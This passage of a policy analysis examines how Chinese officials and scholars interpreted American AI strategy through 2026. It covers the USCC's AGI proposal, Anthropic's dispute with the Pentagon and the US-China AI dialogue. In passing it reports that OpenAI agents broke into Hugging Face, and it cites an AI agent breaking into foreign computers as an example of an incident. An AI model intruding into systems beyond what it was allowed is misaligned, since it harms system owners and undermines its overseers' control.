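The confusion over Stargate is easy to understand. Trump announced it at the White House on his first full day in office. OpenAI promised that the project would secure American leadership in AI and provide a "strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. Biden's January order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), had also told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three federal sites each that private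 companies could lease for advanced AI data centres. But the companies had to pay for the construction.

An analyst who relies on official texts can still confuse company and state if he doesn't check who is paying. Stargate, for example, is a company's announcement of $500 billion, which is 2,500 times the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards. If he mistakes it for a funded state programme aimed at military superiority, he will give it far too much weight.

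Dong Ting, another contributor to the collection, describes a similar mistake with disinformation. When two countries distrust each other, people on one side may conclude within hours that the other government ordered an anonymous video.

### Xiao Qian on the AI Action Plan

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, wrote *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) soon after the Action Plan's release. She reads the plan as a call to use more AI in the armed forces to keep American military superiority around the world. She highlights proposals for the Pentagon to make agreements with cloud companies to secure computing power in a major conflict, and to turn military colleges into centres of AI research and training.

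Her article gives these measures two paragraphs and spends much more space on deregulation, data centres and chip factories, roughly as the plan does. She treats military superiority as one aim among several and doesn't mention defeating China's nuclear deterrent, though a reader looking for proof that Washington wants military superiority could still quote her.

According to Xiao, Biden and Trump both wanted to preserve American technological leadership and win the global competition. This shared goal may be more telling than any single sentence in the plan, because the two presidents disagreed about so much else. In her account, they differed in method, with Trump removing rules that he thought slowed companies down.

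She attributes the change to the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley founders and investors who want fewer rules on business. She names David Sacks, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and argues that the Action Plan reflects the movement's core principles. So she takes private beliefs seriously, but only after the people who hold them have gained influence over an official document.

Xiao also exaggerates the links between company and state. She calls Stargate a large-scale "national initiative" that the administration launched, although she adds that private companies promised the money. She describes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as the former chief executive of Scale AI, but he was a managing director there. In the Tsinghua collection nine months later, she still complains that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates American policy discussions, and she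 links that talk to export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances. She does not ask Americans to account for a particular executive's essay in either piece.

### Deployments and second-strike capability

Qi's essay goes further into military matters than the others. He warns that AI could help the stronger of two nuclear powers find and effectively strike the other's deterrent forces, which would tempt it to eliminate its rival's second-strike capability. If the weaker side doubted its weapons would survive, it might feel it had to use them or lose them.

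Qi's worry comes from the development of reconnaissance and strike technology. He doesn't cite Aschenbrenner or Amodei, who describe the same danger, and he doesn't claim that Washington aims to disarm a rival. He also doesn't name the stronger side, though China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. A Chinese planner who agreed with him would prepare for an American disarming strike even without evidence that anyone in Washington had planned one.

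Qi cites official American texts, but as evidence of restraint. They include an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI and Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre, likewise relies on the agreement between Xi and Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

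These scholars may be choosing reassuring documents because they want more talks. But their choice shows that trusting official texts can reduce a rival's suspicion as well as increase it.

Qi thinks China and the United States both want to use new technology to shift the balance of power in their own favour, which makes their competition worse than a misunderstanding. His view differs from the usual account of the security dilemma, in which neither state has to want more than it has. If he is right, better information about intentions would not calm either side, because each would learn that its suspicions were partly correct.

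His remedy includes pledges by nuclear powers not to use the weapons first. This is somewhat at odds with his own observation that signals of restraint have done little to slow military competition. A no-first-use pledge is also fairly easy to make, and China could not verify an American one by looking at American missiles, because the pledge would not change them.

Giving most weight to acts is also dangerous when an act is accidental, such as an AI malfunction. In the Chinese edition, Qi proposes a communication channel only to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked or still spreading. The two governments would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the incident began, which sectors it affected and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later.

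All these readers are Chinese, so their views don't show how Russian officials or analysts read the Action Plan or the Pentagon's strategy. The Lancaster study discusses Russia only as a country whose military AI Chinese writers examine, and some of those writers think Russia is ahead of China in practical use. Russian readings could differ from Chinese ones, since Russia has a much larger nuclear arsenal and a smaller AI industry to protect.

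### Official texts as cheap talk

Officials write for voters and industry as well as for foreign governments. Investors and founders were a main audience at the Action Plan's launch, and a White House aide who drafts a plan to please them may not consider how China will react.

Presidents can also revoke official texts with little political damage. The notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record that Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order on 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it. Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. A president who breaks his own promise may lose support, but a successor can revoke it with a signature and may please his own supporters by doing so.

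Lu's history includes the infrastructure order but not its revocation, so a reader would think the order was still part of American strategy in June 2026.

However, a policy can outlast the revoked order that set it out. Biden wanted companies to build AI data centres in the United States with clean power and high labour standards. Trump kept the goal of building them, issued a new order to speed up their permits and began loosening environmental rules. An analyst could compare the two presidents' texts and give more weight to what appears in both. Both presidents wanted to keep the most advanced AI in the United States, while the clean-power provisions look in hindsight like one party's preference.

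Even that comparison can mislead, because both parties might keep the same language about American leadership just to win the support of AI companies and of voters who worry about China. Government spending is a stricter test of intent, and Biden's order required little of it. The government offered companies land and faster permits but left them to pay for the data centres and their power supply.

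## Congressional commissions as a disputed middle case

Reports by congressional commissions have official standing because Congress chooses most or all of the members, but they don't provide funding, and nobody has to follow their advice. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably group such a report with either official documents or think-tank papers.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has done the most to raise the question for AI. Congress created it in October 2000 to report annually on how trade with China affects American national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its 12 members.

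The commissioners have access to information that an essayist doesn't. For USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings and received classified briefings from government departments and intelligence agencies. But the briefings they list were mostly about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so a commissioner may be well informed about China's plans without having any special knowledge of American ones.

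### The AGI recommendation

The commission released its 2024 report on 19 November, two weeks after Trump won his second term. It made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, though the commission named no sum. It also proposed that Congress direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts the government's orders ahead of everyone else's.

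Dean Ball, who later helped to write the AI Action Plan, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would give the government priority access to Nvidia's chips, data centre space and electrical transformers, but would not let it seize private property. He thought the cost might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The commission's recommendation doesn't explain what the government would do with AGI once it had it. A suspicious reader could read the name "Manhattan Project" and the defense secretary's role as signs of military intent, though the rating the secretary would assign is a purchasing tool. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of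 AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, which also covers biotechnology, export controls and cheap parcels from China, so the vote doesn't show that all 12 wanted a race to AGI. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), her speech at the launch, covers competition in AI and chips but doesn't mention the AGI proposal. She had left security matters to her vice chair, so the omission means little by itself.

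### The evidence offered for a race

The commission's own account of the competition gives little reason for an emergency programme. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter that contains the recommendation, the USCC found that the United States led in most of what AI development needs, including advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind.

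According to the chapter, 119 of the almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 appeared to relate directly to AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. The commission also reported that Chinese military experts think AI could help to track an adversary's submarines and land-based nuclear forces. It thus attributed to China an interest in the same capability that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe. But none of this requires AGI, and Ball doubted that large general-purpose models would drive uses such as autonomous drones and target recognition.

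Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* makes the sharpest criticism. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Obsolete found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report, which mentions AGI only in recommending a race to build it. Obsolete compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist.

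Obsolete also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. Their definition of AGI first requires systems "as good as or better than" people, then systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. MeriTalk quoted the definition at the time as saying AGI would "usurp" those minds, but the published report now uses "surpass".

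Ball suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the proposal as a trial balloon. Kuiken's account partly fits this. He told Axios that he had put the idea to his colleagues himself, arguing that China might surprise them at any time and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. The release of DeepSeek's R1 two months later made his warning seem more credible. R1 showed that a Chinese company was close behind, but it didn't show that the state had a programme to build AGI. In April 2026 a Brookings researcher told Congress that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

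Kuiken's argument would also justify an American race whatever the evidence showed, since China might always be further ahead than it looks. A Chinese reader who knows that Beijing has no such programme could conclude that Americans want AGI for reasons other than defence. The commission itself noted that China's national technology programmes often grew out of fear of stronger foreign powers, citing its 1964 atomic bomb.

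### Helberg, Palantir and the State Department

When Helberg voted for the report, he was already advising Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and the company could expect to gain from a large federal AI programme. Analysts should therefore discount his enthusiasm as they would a chief executive's, even though he spoke as a member of an official body.

Trump later gave Helberg a senior economic policy post at the State Department. By the test that worked for the people who wrote the chip controls, this should have made his views count for more. But his department doesn't fund AI research or set the Pentagon's priorities. Ball, who had criticised the proposal within days of its release, went to the White House, and the Action Plan he helped to draft contains no Manhattan Project for AGI. An analyst who followed only Helberg's career would have wrongly expected the administration to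 adopt the proposal.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 as a temporary body chaired by Eric Schmidt. It had 15 members, three of them chosen by the defense and commerce secretaries. The commission published its final report in March 2021. Its recommendations included making the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 and keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

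The commission's staff drafted legal text that lawmakers could copy into bills, and Congress began using its interim advice before the final report. As the commission had suggested, the defence act that became law in January 2021 set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The number of its proposals that became law depends on whether partial adoption counts and whether the commission gets credit for ideas lawmakers already had. A bill to subsidise American chip factories, which the commission supported, was before Congress in mid-2020.

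The commission asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress approved far less.

One of the commission's proposals took effect through diplomacy. In its 2021 report, the commission advised Washington to state that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, three days before the USCC called for an AI race. Anyone reading the 2021 report only for signs of a bid for dominance would have missed this proposal, although the same commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

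### Chinese reactions

Nine days after the USCC released its AGI proposal, the state newspaper China Daily published *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), which presented the proposal as one of two ways the commission had gone further than before. The other was a call to end China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that protects its exports from much higher American tariffs.

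The only Chinese scholar in the article, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, talked about trade. She or the reporters may have thought it more urgent than AGI, since losing normal trade status could have exposed Chinese goods to a tariff of at least 35%. The comment on AGI came from Anthony Moretti, a communication professor in Pennsylvania, who said Americans treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat. He then turned to data collection and did not discuss how an American AGI might affect the military balance.

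A year later the Global Times attacked the commission's next report in *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025). Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University called that report a "highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". The article blamed "anti-China forces in Congress" for trying to spoil an improvement in relations, but credited the Trump administration with some flexibility. On this reading, the commission's reports show what one faction wants the government to do.

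Chinese officials had dismissed the commission's work well before its AGI proposal. When its 2021 report criticised Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong, the Chinese foreign ministry's office there called the report a pack of lies, according to Global Times' *USCC report a pack of lies and far-fetched analogies* (2021). Such denunciations are routine, so this one is little evidence of whether anyone in Beijing studied the report.

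China's treatment of the commissioners may be more informative. Kuiken led a delegation there in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that many of the meetings he requested never took place. The Chinese news site Guancha called the USCC hawkish and quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Simon thought that letting Chinese technology executives speak frankly to it would carry risks for little gain. Officials would have had less to fear from such meetings if they believed the commission had no influence, though they may also have wanted to snub a critic.

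None of the Chinese scholars in these articles discusses the AGI recommendation. Lu Chuanying's history of American AGI strategy, the longest Chinese treatment of the subject discussed so far, relies on executive branch documents.

### Whether the Genesis Mission carried out the proposal

Trump's Genesis Mission order invoked the Manhattan Project a year after the commission did. The details don't support the conclusion that the president had adopted the commission's idea, though someone who reads proposals as previews of policy could take the shared reference as proof that he had.

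| | USCC recommendation (November 2024) | Genesis Mission order (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Race to AGI and acquire it | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Who acts | Congress, then the executive branch | The president, through the Department of Energy |
| Money | New funding and multi-year contracts; no sum named | Depends on what Congress appropriates |
| Military role | Defense secretary gives AI supplies top priority | National security is one of several aims |

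The two texts share a historical comparison and a sense of urgency, but this is weak evidence of a link because Americans compare so many large technology projects to the Manhattan Project. A DX rating for AI supplies would have been much stronger evidence, since few people would think of that independently, but the order doesn't include one. Lu does count the order as part of the American pursuit of AGI, so a Chinese reader might still connect the two texts.

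Congress itself has done much less than the commission asked. In the defence act of December 2025, it told the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. That shows lawmakers take the subject seriously, but a committee takes few resources and doesn't commit them to anything.

### What a commission report predicts

The recommendation immediately below the AGI project in the commission's 2024 report fared much better. It called for ending the exemption that let parcels worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. Trump ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for goods from other countries that August. But the Biden administration had already proposed narrowing it two months before the report came out, and Trump could act without new funding from Congress. The AGI project had no such earlier proposal behind it and needed a very large appropriation.

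So a commission's report is more useful as a guide to which existing ideas have support in Congress than as a forecast of new programmes. Analysts can also check whether the commission repeats a proposal in later years. In 2025 it wanted a national initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By August 2026 Kuiken, now vice chair, was calling a national data strategy "our most important" recommendation. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia (2026) highlighted from that November's report concern security checks on Chinese open-weight models and limits on chip exports. The commission hadn't dropped AGI altogether, since *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper from March, still repeats its definition of the term.

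The earlier arithmetic, again with invented figures, can show how much weight this deserves. Suppose such a recommendation is 30% likely if the American state seeks dominance and 20% likely if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.5, which moves an analyst from 50% to 60%, a little more than an executive's essay would. Suppose also that a state seeking dominance has a 30% chance of funding the project within two years, and any other state has a 5% chance. If two years pass without funding, the ratio for that evidence is 70 to 95, and the analyst's estimate falls to 52.5%.

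## When companies and the government disagreed in public in 2026

Anthropic and the US government disagreed in public twice in 2026, which suggests that American AI companies and the state do not act as one. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea. Chinese officials and commentators responded to both disputes, and their responses show how far they distinguish a company's aims from the state's.

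### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fell out over its terms, as Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

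On 23 February 2026 Hegseth summoned Anthropic and demanded that it remove Claude's restrictions on military use, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic published its distillation accusation the same day, so it was in dispute with both Washington and Beijing. Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to Hegseth's demand.

Yang (2026) describes the government's quick response in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, a China Daily article. On 27 February the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 5 March the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for companies from adversary countries. Defence contractors now had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their military work. Soon after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's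 classified networks.

Anthropic lost a large customer in the dispute, and its willingness to accept that loss is evidence that it meant what it said about limits. The Pentagon wanted control over its software enough to give up a model that, according to Western reports cited by Yang, it had just used in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Its desire for control doesn't prove that it sought dominance, since a government with no such aim might also object to a contractor deciding which missions its software could support.

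Suppose a state that seeks dominance is 80% likely to insist on unrestricted use, and any other state is 60% likely to. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so an analyst who sees a state insist would raise the probability that it seeks dominance from 50% to about 57%, hardly more than after reading an executive's essay.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, a federal judge blocked the wider ban on Claude. The judge later found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

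In Washington, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law addresses a supplier's actions, not its motives, and did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter the model to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

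After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it on defence work, but other agencies could still buy it. The rulings decide whom the Pentagon may refuse to deal with, and neither forces Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

### Chinese readings of the dispute

Chinese commentators wrote about the dispute in the weeks after it began, long before these rulings. Many enjoyed seeing Anthropic's own government treat it like Huawei after the company had pressed Washington to keep advanced chips from China.

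The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveys articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets. Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. They argued that American AI companies tell Washington their technology is vital to national security because this helps them win contracts and favourable rules, and that the government then concludes the technology is too important for a company to control. Amodei had once compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which left him badly placed to object when the military wanted full use of his industry's products.

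On this reading, rivals may have reason to pay attention to company rhetoric even if it is salesmanship. A sales pitch may be unreliable evidence of the state's present aims, but it can still give officials a reason to demand more later. An analyst in Beijing might doubt that Amodei's essays show what Washington wants and still expect them to strengthen the Pentagon's position.

Many commentators argued that the state always wins such a contest. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet translated by ChinaTalk, wrote that idealists like Anthropic end up under "the wheels of power", and that the race to AGI has no neutral zone. Others in the Atlantic Council survey said that companies may decide whether to join defence programmes but cannot tell armies how to use the technology. Some pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training when its models reached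 set danger thresholds. That is a poor example, because the promise covered the development of new models, not their military use.

The prediction was partly right, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and found another supplier within days. But Anthropic kept its limits, won one of its two cases, and remained popular with the public. Yang notes that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store and that Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose.

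The dispute also bears on the projection hypothesis, the idea that Chinese analysts assume American companies serve their state as Chinese companies do. None of the commentators quoted by ChinaTalk or the Atlantic Council calls the dispute staged, as they might have if they believed Anthropic took orders from Washington. Yet many of them assumed that only the government had any power, and expected the dispute to end as it would in China, where, according to ChinaTalk, nobody had ever pretended that AI companies could limit military use. Few seem to have expected a judge to rule against the Pentagon.

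Washington has long warned that Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. Some Chinese writers applied the same argument to the United States, asking why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon could compel companies to help it. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security' has become a political tool" for making companies serve the government.

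The Guancha column Xinzhi Observatory took the minority view that Amodei consistently feared unconstrained AI in anyone's hands. The columnist accepted that Anthropic had joined America's technological competition with China, but did not think the company's position started from hostility to any particular country.

Chinese scholars who study military AI paid more attention to the Pentagon than to Anthropic's motives. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, told Yang that language models such as Claude are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's push could set off a global arms race. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre, said that punishing a company for its safeguards teaches other companies to put contracts first. Both men saw some merit in Anthropic's limits. Jiang also warned that commercial and military technology could become harder to tell apart. That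 would give foreign analysts more reason to count American companies' products as military assets, whatever the companies say the products are for.

Readers in Taiwan, which may one day need American military help, often drew the opposite lesson. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of Taiwan's defence research institute, imagined other American companies refusing as Anthropic had while China put AI into its forces without restraint, and asked whether that world would be safer. He thought the refusal showed a weakness of democracies. On a Taiwanese stock-market forum, one user asked whether the founder of DeepSeek would dare to tell the Chinese army how it could use his models.

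### What the Chinese ministries were answering in March

Chinese officials spoke about American military AI twice in early March, both times in answer to questions about what the American government had reportedly done. Their statements carry more authority than anything in the press.

On 3 March, a reporter from Shenzhen TV asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about tools that would automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and said it had been planting itself in China's critical infrastructure since before AI. She added that Washington even asks big technology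 companies to serve its "geopolitical, political and military targets" directly.

Mao held the government responsible because, in her account, it gives the companies military work. She named no companies and didn't say that they want American dominance. She responded to reports of talks, before anyone had signed a contract.

Eight days later China's defence ministry published an exchange between its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, and an unnamed reporter. The reporter asked about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and the American military's use of it against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned that unrestricted military use could lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He said China opposes using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty.

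Jiang's statement comes closer than any other official Chinese statement from 2026 to accusing Washington of seeking military dominance through AI. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported it as a response to the Pentagon's demand. Jiang stated a principle without applying it to the United States himself, but the question made the target obvious. He did not mention Amodei, the AI Action Plan or nuclear deterrents.

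In the ministry's bilingual text, the Chinese term for "dominance" is *baquan*, which is usually translated as "hegemony" and which Chinese officials have applied to American conduct for decades. An American who reads only the English could think Jiang was responding to the language of AI dominance in White House documents, when he may just have been using a stock phrase. The English version also makes a firmer commitment than the Chinese. It says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, while the Chinese version calls for human primacy in military AI without an equivalent requirement.

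### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September, the argument was about how fast anyone should develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities so that work on safety can keep up. He argued that AI had started to help build its own successors, and he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

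The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea, and Altman promised to bring evaluators into OpenAI too.

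Amodei also gave a familiar warning in the essay that America and everyone else would be in grave danger if China got ahead. He wanted to keep the limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

Trump rejected the call the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". The White House accord with AI companies later that month did little to change this position because it was voluntary.

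Trump's remark is better evidence of American policy than Amodei's essay, because Trump, as president, has authority that Amodei lacks. But the remark is evidence only that he wants to win a race, and winning could mean having better products, a stronger army or both.

### The question on 14 September

On Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, criticised people who spread threat narratives about AI. News reports differ on which narratives he meant because they describe the question he was answering differently.

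Xinhua's Chinese report gives it in full. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman, Musk and others had called on AI companies to slow down, and that Amodei had described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security, then asked for the ministry's view. Guo replied that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that spreading "various threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interests.

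The question therefore covered both the call for restraint and the claim about China, and Guo gave one answer to both. Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), mentions both parts. Xinhua's Russian service presents his reply as a comment on the call to slow down and omits Amodei's claim about China. A report credited to the state broadcaster CCTV mentions only a question about American AI companies that call China's AI a threat. A Russian reader could conclude that Beijing regards worries about losing control of AI as scaremongering, while a Chinese reader of the CCTV report would think Guo was simply defending his country.

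The second interpretation fits Guo's words better, because a proposal to keep chips from China could be both confrontation and vicious competition, while a proposal that everyone slow down is neither. But "various" is vague, and Guo never said whether China would consider slowing down.

Guo's reply broke the pattern of March, since this time a spokesperson was commenting on a private essay. It was also much milder, accusing nobody, whereas Mao had accused the American government by name. Guo may have thought a company head deserved less of a response, but Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later, so the ministry had reason to be polite about any American.

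State media were less polite about the essay. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions for containing China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes another passage from the editorial, which accuses Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The newspaper thus attributed a private essay to the American state on the same day that President Trump dismissed the essay's main proposal, though the editorial may have gone to press before he spoke.

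Alberto makes the same kind of mistake about China's reaction. He writes that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from a newspaper. American readers who confuse the two will overestimate how strongly Beijing has reacted.

The Global Times had some basis for connecting Amodei to Washington. He and the administration disagreed about slowing down, but both wanted to stop distillation and keep the most advanced chips from China. Analysts at Fudan University likewise used an Anthropic policy paper from May to illustrate a debate in Washington about preserving American technological dominance. A Chinese reader who cares mainly about chips will see Amodei and the administration as allies, even when they disagree about other things.

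### Whether calls for restraint earn any credit

If Amodei's commercial motives are a reason to doubt his arguments for dominance, they are also a reason to doubt his arguments for restraint, because Anthropic was still preparing its share sale and a reputation for caution could help the sale. Chinese critics, however, did not doubt both equally. The Global Times treated his demands concerning China as sincere and his worries about safety as cover for them.

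A hypothetical example shows why a Chinese reader might fairly treat Amodei's proposals for a slowdown and for chip controls as one. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months ahead and slow down so that a year's progress takes them 18 months. If Chinese laboratories keep working at their old speed, they will make 18 months' progress and cut the lead to six months. The lead stays at 12 months only if chip controls slow the Chinese laboratories by the same proportion. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei sees the American lead as a limit on how far the democracies can slow. The slowdown he proposes therefore depends partly on holding China back.

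Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a more general objection from some Chinese experts. They say the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. They also ask why Washington doesn't regulate its own companies first if it is really worried. On this theory, an American call for restraint is a sign that the United States feels its lead is slipping, and isn't evidence of peaceful aims.

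Yet Anthropic's refusal in February earned sympathetic comments from Sun, Jiang and Xinzhi Observatory. One explanation is that Anthropic lost a contract by refusing the Pentagon, while Amodei gave up little at the time by writing an essay about slowing down. Another is that the refusal suited these commentators because it embarrassed the American military, while the essay did not because it asked for chip controls. Both explanations fit the reactions that followed.

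A company that accepted a serious limit on itself while still supporting chip controls could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators comes close, but the Global Times still attacked the essay, which is slight evidence for convenience. The promise may also have been too small a sacrifice to impress anyone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. Binding laws would be a better test, because a company couldn't drop them when they became inconvenient.

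Chinese officials also call for restraint. Two days after Guo's reply, Defence Minister Dong Jun urged countries to hold security dialogues on AI and agree on rules, in a speech at the Xiangshan Forum, a military conference in Beijing. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that he was worried about misuse by armed forces. His proposal was close to the last step of Amodei's plan, but governments would negotiate it and China would help write the terms.

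### The dialogue between the governments

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, but it took months to organise. In August, Chinese officials had only recently been asking what was on the agenda so that they could decide whom to send, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. A social media account linked to CCTV used the delay to criticise Claude, which it accused of covert monitoring, and then wrote that "America's own frontier models" had developed in a distorted direction. The account was using a private company's product to criticise the United States in a negotiation between governments.

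Three reports give both governments' accounts of what their leaders agreed on. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* covers May, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* covers September, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) covers November.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol", partly to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
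| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel; Xi liked the term "super intelligence" | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and an incident channel; China "respects" the American wording |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes; no autonomy for major military actions | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

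Foreign analysts could easily misread the American account in September. Trump had decided that "super intelligence" was a better name for AI of every kind, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to use it. Researchers reserve the word for AI far beyond the best human experts, but in Trump's usage a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could be about ordinary chatbots. A search of American documents for "superintelligence" will find many more examples after September 2026, though only the vocabulary has changed.

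The incident channel is modest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects it to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

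Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China now had a dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is Russian state media, but its report on his remarks does not give Moscow's view of them.

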